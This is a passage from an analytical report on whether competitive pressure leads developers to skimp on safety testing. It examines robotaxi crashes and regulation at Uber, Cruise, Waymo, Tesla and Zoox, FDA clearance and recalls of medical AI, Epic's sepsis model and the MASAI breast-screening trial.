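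The staffing decision fits the race model best, since Uber cut corners by halving the crews to test with more cars. But a company without rivals might also want cheaper testing, and the NTSB did not ask why Uber wanted more cars on the road. The decision about the Volvo's brakes had a technical reason, radar interference, but Uber later solved this by changing the frequency of its own radar, which it could have done before the crash. Uber was also behind Waymo, which would fit the race experiment's tentative finding that players who fall behind take more risks, but a single company is weak evidence for it.

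The shortcuts did not save Uber time. It stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. Testing resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and the Volvo's automatic braking switched on. In 2020 Uber agreed to hand its self-driving division over to Aurora, another developer. An Arizona prosecutor had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

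### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. By 2023 Cruise and Waymo were competing on the same San Francisco streets. On 10 August, California's utilities commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while the department investigated. Meanwhile, Cruise was opening or preparing services in other cities, including Austin, Phoenix and Houston.

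On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over. As the car did so, it dragged the woman, who was still underneath, for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

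Cruise met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video without describing the dragging themselves. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Many at Cruise were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the first impact. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. They did not find that anyone had set out to deceive the regulators.

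The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November. A year later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Losing the permits and a year did far more damage than the fine, which was trivial for General Motors, which had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

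General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand. It did not cite the accident, though Cruise would surely have been further along without it.

There is some evidence that competition with Waymo made Cruise hurry, although Quinn Emanuel's list of causes doesn't include it. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that people inside the company blamed a culture of speed over safety, and that Vogt had wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber dominated Lyft, its smaller rival. Nobody produced such testimony about motives in the Tempe investigation, but the people giving it here were anonymous and were explaining a disaster after the fact, when it is tempting to blame the boss. Competition also explains the pace of expansion better than it explains the silence about the 20 feet, since a company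 that wants to beat a rival has good reason to keep its regulators' trust.

In both accidents the victim was a pedestrian who had never bought a ride, as in the example of the faulty brakes.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, and no other robotaxi company gave researchers comparable figures for the years up to 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund, used those figures to make the best independent comparison with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the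 police, and in 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

The IIHS researchers had to adjust the crash data to make a fair comparison, because driverless-car companies report crashes that human drivers don't. Companies that test or run driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Until 2025 they had to report even trivial ones, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers don't report those, and about half of all human crashes go unreported. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with cases in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each one. Crashes that set off an airbag counted, but those in which somebody complained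 of pain and walked away usually did not.

Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed, including 89 of Waymo cars, 50 of Cruise cars and 10 of Zoox cars. Sixty-four of the 89 Waymo crashes happened with no human supervising, a rate of about 1.3 per million miles. If that rate is 68% below the human rate, human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance.

A count of 64 is large enough to be informative. If crashes happen independently, chance alone would usually move it between about 49 and 82, which corresponds to a reduction of between 59% and 75%. Deciding which crashes count adds more uncertainty than chance does. Someone stricter or more lenient could get a different number, though Waymo's count would have to more than triple to erase the difference. The real gap may also be larger, because people fail to report many crashes of the kind the researchers would have counted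 for Waymo.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. An overall figure therefore depends partly on where the cars did most of their driving, and it may not apply to a city with snow.

Fifty million miles is also too few to draw conclusions about deaths. Americans have roughly one traffic death for every 80 million miles they drive, so even average drivers would probably have killed nobody over that distance. Waymo's own later analysis of 271 million miles found 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt, Ibrahim reports in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*. Waymo has a commercial interest in these figures, but they point in the same direction as the institute's.

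Some sceptics would prefer a harder comparison than the average driver, because that average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), describes such a comparison, an analysis with the reinsurer Swiss Re that included newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance features. Waymo estimates that over 25 million miles, its cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

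Robotaxis can also let blind people, and old people who can no longer drive, go out alone. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026.

### School buses and closed freeways

Crash rates do not include cases in which a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Austin's school district recorded 19 cases in which Waymo's cars failed to stop properly, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was still crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more cases.

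NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo had updated the software on all its cars by November, and in December it filed a formal recall, which for software means an update. The update did not fully fix the fault. Most of the violations NHTSA knows of happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, and in November 2026 the agency began to investigate whether the recall had worked. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The NTSB is separately investigating the school bus violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Both agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

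The same month, the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the country. On 19 November it filed two more recalls. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had led to no collisions. The other followed a collision and was for cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recalls covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

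This doesn't overturn the crash figures, but it limits what they can show. Waymo's cars avoid ordinary collisions better than people do, but they still sometimes break a rule that every human driver knows. If the software ignores a school bus, every car in the fleet may do the same, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to that driver.

The episode is also evidence of how well Waymo's internal checks work. Peña testified that a safety board made up of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and a co-chief executive must approve every software update and fleet expansion. The school-bus update would have gone through that process. An outside auditor had also confirmed that the company's method for arguing that its cars are safe met industry standards.

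Nobody has produced a document or witness showing that competition was to blame here, although Waymo was expanding quickly while Tesla and Zoox were entering the market. A fleet that drives in more places will encounter more unusual situations even if its owner is in no hurry.

### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla and Zoox, which Amazon owns, are Waymo's main American rivals, and they have taken quite different technical approaches. The table shows where the three companies stood in late 2026.

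| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, radar and lidar | Cameras | Cameras, radar, lidar and infrared |
| Vehicles | Existing models with added equipment | Model Y and the two-seat Cybercab | Its own design, without steering wheel or pedals |
| Size | 4,488 vehicles in 15 cities | 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October | More than 1 million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas |
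| Regulators in 2026 | School-bus inquiry, freeway ban in California, two recalls in November | Federal investigation after the Cybercab's launch | First federal approval to charge for rides without human controls |

Leaving out lidar makes Tesla's cars cheaper to build. Tesla argues that cameras are enough because people drive with their eyes alone. Its critics answer that a second kind of sensor can detect what a camera misses in glare or darkness. Crash data could in principle settle this disagreement, but it can't yet.

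Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026. In July its head of AI told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 miles this way with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By mid-October the company was reporting 3.11 million miles without an injury. Police in the United States record roughly one crash with an injury for every two million miles of driving, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would have about a one-in-five chance of driving 3.11 million miles without one. For 380,000 miles the chance would be over 80%, so the July figure was almost no evidence of safety. Tesla's record would look better compared with human driving on city streets alone, because people crash more per mile there than on motorways. Still, Waymo's analysis covers about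 87 times as many miles.

Tesla's crash reports are hard to interpret for other reasons too. NHTSA had received 43 of them about its robotaxis, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article that AI wrote and a person edited. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph. Dividing 43 by Tesla's 3.11 million miles would not give a meaningful crash rate, because the reports include crashes with a safety monitor on board and the mileage excludes those trips. Crashes of Cybercabs with test drivers are in a separate federal database, which lists four from September, two of them with minor injuries. Tesla had the descriptions of all four redacted as confidential.

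In five of Tesla's robotaxi crashes, a remote employee had taken over the car beforehand, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarises the car news site Electrek. One car hit a metal fence at 8 mph. It is unclear whether such a crash should count against the software or the person. Waymo avoids this problem because its remote staff advise the software and do not drive. Tesla doesn't publish how often its remote staff step in, so outsiders can't tell whether five crashes is a lot for the number of times they do.

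Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to ordinary owners. According to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026), a Tesla vice president told the Senate that cars using it go 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with an American average of 699,000. This compares fairly new cars, driven by a computer and an attentive human together, with all other cars on the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with this system after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

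The Cybercab went into service in Austin in September 2026, and NHTSA began investigating (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). Zoox took longer and sought approval before launching. Its vehicles have no steering wheel, so they need an exemption from federal standards that assume one. In July it won the first American approval for a limited paid service with such vehicles (Claims Journal, *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls*, 2026). The exemption covers at most 2,500 cars a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). Zoox began service in Santa Monica in November, carrying only employees and their friends and families, and plans to offer public rides in 2027.

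This looks cautious, but Zoox's crash rate can't be calculated without its mileage, so its 10 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 could be a good record or a bad one. Companies have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Did the safest company win?

Uber and Cruise had terrible accidents and no longer develop robotaxis, while Waymo, which has the best evidence of safety, is far ahead. The market's reward for safety explains only part of this outcome, so it is weak evidence that competition in other fields would punish carelessness without much outside help.

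However, customers played little part in these setbacks. Uber's test cars were carrying no passengers when the Tempe crash happened. Uber withdrew the cars itself, and Arizona then suspended its testing. In San Francisco, the DMV took Cruise's cars off the road. Passengers would have struggled to choose the safest company anyway, because Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all claim to be safer than human drivers and only Waymo publishes enough data to check. For robotaxis, the ruinous setback in the race model was largely a decision by public officials. It depended on their having permits to withdraw and on their finding out what had happened, which they almost failed to do in Cruise's case.

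Money is the other obvious explanation for Waymo's lead. Alphabet paid for eleven years of work before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, and kept paying afterwards, which few owners can afford to do. Waymo may have been careful partly because starting first and having a rich parent gave it time. Its lead may therefore be a cause of its safety as well as a result of it. General Motors was rich too, but its shareholders expected returns from selling cars, and it gave up on robotaxis after about eight years.

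Looking only at survivors and famous failures can miss careful companies that closed without a serious accident or an NTSB report. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without any accident like those of Uber and Cruise. Its owners had decided that the business would take too long to become profitable.

Luck also plays a bigger part than the two stories suggest. Suppose a company's test cars are ten times as deadly as human drivers, killing one person per eight million miles on average. Over four million miles, the company has about a 60% chance of killing nobody. A fatal accident is therefore an unreliable sign of which company is the most careless, although the records from Tempe did show plenty of carelessness when examined.

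Robotaxi accidents are sudden, public and easy to trace to one company, and officials had the power to stop the cars. Under those conditions, skipping precautions turned out to be expensive. That probably taught the remaining companies to be more careful, and Zoox's slow start may be an example. But it is not much evidence that customers will pay for safety.

### The argument from China

Companies also point to foreign rivals when they ask for new laws. Peña told the Senate committee in February 2026 that the United States was "locked in a global race with Chinese AV [autonomous vehicle] companies" and warned that, without national legislation, those companies would set the technical and safety standards for the rest of the world. Tesla's witness made much the same argument. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), the chairman, Ted Cruz, had already announced the hearing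 in these terms and complained about the "patchwork" of state laws. The industry's trade association asked Congress to put a national framework into that year's big transport bill (Farrah, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026).

Waymo wants some regulation loosened, and above all wants to end the rule that cars must have steering wheels and pedals. But it also wants stricter rules that would require every manufacturer to present documented evidence that its system is safe, and would set up a national database of crashes and miles, filling the gap that IIHS complains about. Waymo already provides both kinds of information voluntarily, so the new requirements would be a small burden for it and a larger one for its newer rivals. Common standards also held back entrants in the model by Jagadeesan and colleagues. This isn't a reason to reject the idea, but it explains why a market leader might sincerely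 ask for more rules.

The most contested part is whether to have uniform national rules. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, allow cars without manual controls and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Waymo's industry group supported the bill, and unions opposed it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February, after Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support. In May another House committee approved a transport bill with national rules for commercial self-driving vehicles. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thought it unclear whether Congress would agree on anything broader.

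A single set of national rules would save companies a lot of trouble. But a California agency took the two most forceful actions against robotaxis since the Tempe crash, suspending Cruise and banning Waymo from freeways. A law that took this power from California would need to give it to a federal regulator that would act as quickly.

The race with China is a weak argument for haste in the United States. Peña supports federal rules that keep Chinese driving software out of American cars, and Congress may go further. *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban Chinese cars* (2026) reports that members of both parties agreed in December 2026 on a bill, not yet passed, to ban Chinese cars and connected-car software from Chinese suppliers. With Chinese companies shut out of the American market, American companies compete with them in other countries. A large home market would still help the American companies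 by giving them revenue and experience, but state laws don't seem to have held Waymo back much. It went from six metropolitan areas in February 2026 to 15 cities in November (the two counts are not quite comparable) without any new federal law.

The same reasoning appeared on a smaller scale in Washington, D.C., which considered a bill in November that would have allowed up to 200 robotaxis per company. One local business leader urged the council to pass it before Maryland or Virginia took the lead, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. The bill failed when the committee split three to three. Opponents worried about drivers' jobs, and the incoming mayor, Janeese Lewis George, said the city could not be a guinea pig.

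## Medical AI and the rules for entering the market

In the United States, a company that makes diagnostic software, such as a program that reads scans, needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it, just as a robotaxi company in California needs official permission to do business. A company that falls below the FDA's minimum can't sell its product, whereas a team in the race model can skip safety work altogether and still win.

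The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its 4 September 2026 update, about 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier the total was 1,451, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* adds that none of the devices used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The count is approximate because the FDA finds these devices mainly by looking for AI terms in their paperwork.

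### Clearance by resemblance

Nearly all of these devices reached the market by a route called 510(k). The company picks a similar device that is already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to it. If the product is a program to detect tumours, the company usually tests it on stored scans with known diagnoses. The FDA may also ask for a reader study, in which several radiologists interpret the same scans with and without the software. It does not generally ask the company to follow new patients to find out whether they do better.

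A developer whose device has no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route instead, but must then show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. Later products can use that device as their predicate and become predicates themselves. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, whose title gives its main finding, points out that if the first device in such a chain had thin evidence, the rest may inherit the gap.

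Still, 510(k) review is more than a formality. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA looked back over several years of submissions in one category of software that helps radiologists find or diagnose disease, and found that it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had already brought a similar product through review.

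A company could run a proper clinical trial anyway, but it might gain little. Suppose a trial costs $3 million, and its good results persuade more hospitals that software of this kind works, so that each of five competing companies earns an extra $1 million. The company that paid for the trial is $2 million worse off, while its four rivals are each $1 million better off. The industry as a whole gains $2 million, but none of the five would want to pay for the trial. The rivals could also name the tested product as their predicate.

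A company has more reason to run a trial if hospitals will pay more for a tested product. But a trial takes years, during which rivals are selling, and it may go badly. A company with a disappointing trial is worse off than one with no trial.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has adjusted these rules without replacing them. At the end of 2024 it finalised guidance on plans in which a manufacturer describes future updates. Once the FDA accepts a plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application each time. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on the data and documents it expects for AI-enabled devices (Healthcare Brew, 2025).

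In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports doctors' decisions, some of which the law does not treat as a medical device. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency had not asked for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. But *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, found that many existing policies remained and that the revision was not a fundamental deregulation. Urgent alarms, such as sepsis alerts, and programs that analyse medical images still count as devices, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance.

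On 1 April 2026, the FDA rejected a bigger change. Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes software for reading X-rays and CT scans, had petitioned in October 2025 to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review. Under its proposal, a manufacturer that already had one clearance could have launched further products of these types without a new application, if it monitored them after launch and trained their users. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the idea.

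Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would notice if a program went wrong, but the FDA answered that they often can't. When software marks a spot on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it is cancer or a false alarm.

### The recall study

If companies test too little before launch, some faults should appear soon afterwards. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 950 devices that the FDA had cleared by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%. As with Waymo's cars, a recall can mean a correction such as a software update. The 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, including 109 for errors in diagnosis or measurement.

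About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Even so, the researchers estimate that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall.

The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past records, as for devices whose summaries did report it. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.6 to 4.7. Some of the devices with no reported validation may have been tested in studies that their summaries don't mention. A government spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the health department could not confirm the study's numbers.

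A second study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between missing clinical studies and recalls. It covered 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without one, but much of that difference disappeared once the team adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product with its own hardware and no earlier safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty around both figures was far larger than the gap between them. Untested devices still seem likely to fail more often, but other differences between devices may explain part of the gap in recall rates.

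### Is investor pressure to blame?

In the study by Lee and colleagues, companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. After adjustment for clinical validation, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices as for private companies' devices. The researchers suggest that investors may have pressed listed companies to launch faster, but say this needs further study.

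If they are right, this would be evidence of cutting corners under competitive pressure. But publicly traded companies also make different products from private ones. According to Imaging Technology News' *GE Healthcare Tops FDA List of AI Authorizations* (2025), GE HealthCare had topped the FDA's list for four years running, with 100 authorisations by July 2025. It builds scanners as well as software, and a scanner can fail in ways that a program can't, for example by overheating. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold on its own. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference.

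To estimate roughly how much hardware could matter, suppose that listed companies made 53% of the devices in the second study, including every product with hardware. Half of their products would then have hardware. At the recall rates above, about 7.1% of listed companies' devices would have a recall, against 2.1% for private companies. The odds of a recall would be about 3.5 times as high for listed companies, even if they were as careful as private ones. That is less than the study's figure of 5.9 but within its confidence interval of 2.4 to 14.6. Some private companies sell hardware too, so the effect is probably smaller. Hardware could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

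Size could explain some of the rest. A product used in 1,000 hospitals has more users to discover its faults than a product used in 10, and a big company has staff whose job is to handle complaints and file recalls. A small company may have few recalls because its product is better or because it hasn't learned of the product's faults.

One result does fit the investor-pressure explanation better. Among recalled devices, 97% of those from smaller listed companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% for established listed companies and 40% for private ones. But private companies had only about 15 of the 182 recalls, so the 40% is based on very few cases. Following the same companies before and after they went public would give stronger evidence, because it would show whether they began testing less and launching sooner. Investor pressure is plausible, but nobody has yet separated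 its effect from more ordinary explanations.

### A sepsis alarm that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise at first. Federal agencies also judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, so hospitals had good reason to want a program that gave early warning.

Epic, a company whose software stores patients' medical records, released a sepsis model in 2018 without FDA clearance. The model calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from data already in the records system. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the sepsis model.

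*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), an outside test by University of Michigan researchers, checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. At the alarm setting they examined, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%, and only about one in eight of these patients had sepsis.

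Some of the correct alarms were also useless because doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to investigate about 38 alarms to find each such patient, and people who get that many false alarms tend to ignore them.

A common overall measure, the area under the curve or AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference mostly to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted. A model trained this way learns to predict what doctors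 have already noticed, and Epic's model even used whether the patient was getting antibiotics as an input. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic disputed the study, but in 2022 it released a second version with a different kind of model and a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can train this version on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, roughly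 twice the old version's share.

That is a real improvement, though most alarms are still false. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results at Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system. At an alert threshold that caught 82% of cases, clinicians would need to check about nine patients to find one with sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood test often used for suspected sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Neither study measured whether the model saved lives.

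Many hospitals kept the old version long after the Michigan study. In August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations using the new version and more than 100 still using the original. Switching takes work, since a hospital has to match its data to the model's inputs and train the model. But hospitals could read published evidence that the original was poor and could get an improved version from the same supplier, and more than half had not switched after nearly three years. This weakens the case that customers will punish a company for weak evidence.

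Nothing in the published studies suggests that Epic was hurrying to beat a rival. Its strong position may have been the bigger problem, since a hospital that already keeps its records with Epic can add Epic's model more easily than anyone else's. Epic now has rivals. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, a company with origins at Johns Hopkins University, announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis software, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. The company can use the clearance as a selling point, but it will have to persuade hospitals to pay for a separate product.

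### A trial that the manufacturer didn't have to fund

Swedish researchers tested AI for breast screening far more thoroughly than an entry rule would have required. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to regular screening, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, led from Lund University, they randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard method or to reading with AI. The software, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software marking suspicious areas.

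| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

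Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive, so their rate is a good test of whether screening misses dangerous tumours. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports a trial designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher than with standard screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial narrowly met its goal, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Femtech Insider's *ScreenPoint Medical's Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial* presents the 12% reduction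 as an established effect.

The AI method found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would have been more dangerous by the next screening, and others might never have done any harm, in which case treating them was needless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is mostly real, because most of the extra tumours were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

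Even so, this is much better evidence than the Epic model had when it spread, or than 510(k) normally requires. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial. ScreenPoint got a result it can advertise without funding the trial, so MASAI is poor evidence that competition leads companies to test their products well. It does suggest that health systems could get around the problem of the $3 million trial by paying to test the products they will use. Many Swedish regions have since begun using AI in screening.

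### What a minimum standard does to a race

When a rule keeps untested products off the market, a company that skips testing risks losing the whole prize, and that kind of penalty works in a short race. All rivals must spend time on the minimum required tests, so a careful company doesn't lose its lead by doing them.

The old incentives return once products meet the minimum standard for clearance. A company that keeps testing then pays for work its competitors can skip, with no reward unless buyers can tell the difference and care. Companies may then compete only to meet the minimum as cheaply and quickly as they can. The FDA's record of holds is consistent with this, since even experienced companies kept submitting inadequate tests. The holds could also reflect unclear or excessive demands from the regulator, which is Harrison.ai's view.

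A higher minimum standard of evidence for clearance would make all the rivals pay for better evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring tests on new patients before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. The second option would still let products reach patients quickly. The FDA is considering a related approach for generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper proposes testing such devices much as medical schools test doctors, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then in realistic clinical conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper does not commit the agency to anything.

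Companies reply that excessive caution also harms patients. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's response to the FDA's refusal, describes radiologists in Sydney and London using software that checks a chest X-ray for hundreds of findings, while American radiologists work without it. The company objects in particular to the cost of reader studies. It also says that manufacturers remove features to get through review, and that nobody counts these lost features. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

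Delay can do a lot of harm. If AI finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, a country that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,400 cancers by waiting an extra year. But people know that rate only because someone ran the trial. Epic's first model also had encouraging figures, but hospitals that adopted it early got mostly false alarms.

The fixed cost of meeting strict rules can also favour large incumbents. The current minimum requirements do not seem to have shut out smaller companies, since private companies made almost half of the devices in the recall study, although some private companies are large. Requiring a trial on the scale of MASAI would probably shut out smaller companies, unless someone else paid for it.

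Looser rules don't necessarily help newcomers. Harrison.ai, which has nine FDA clearances, would have qualified for the exemption from full review that it proposed. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, a manufacturer needed at least one cleared product of a similar kind to qualify. A start-up would still have had to put its first product through the full review, while its established rivals launched new ones without it.

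## Protein structure prediction and the shared public test

Epic measured its first sepsis model against its own definition of sepsis, and three years passed before outsiders published a large test of it. Developers of programs that predict protein shapes have had an outside test every two years since 1994. They can't choose which proteins are tested, and they must submit their predictions before the correct shapes become public.

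A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Myoglobin, for example, can store oxygen in muscle because it has a pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Biologists can find the order of the amino acids fairly easily. To find the shape, they usually have to grow a crystal of the protein and study how X-rays scatter off it, which is slow and expensive. A program that predicts the shape from the order alone can save much of this work. Drug companies are especially interested, because drugs typically work by attaching to a protein.

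### How the blind test works

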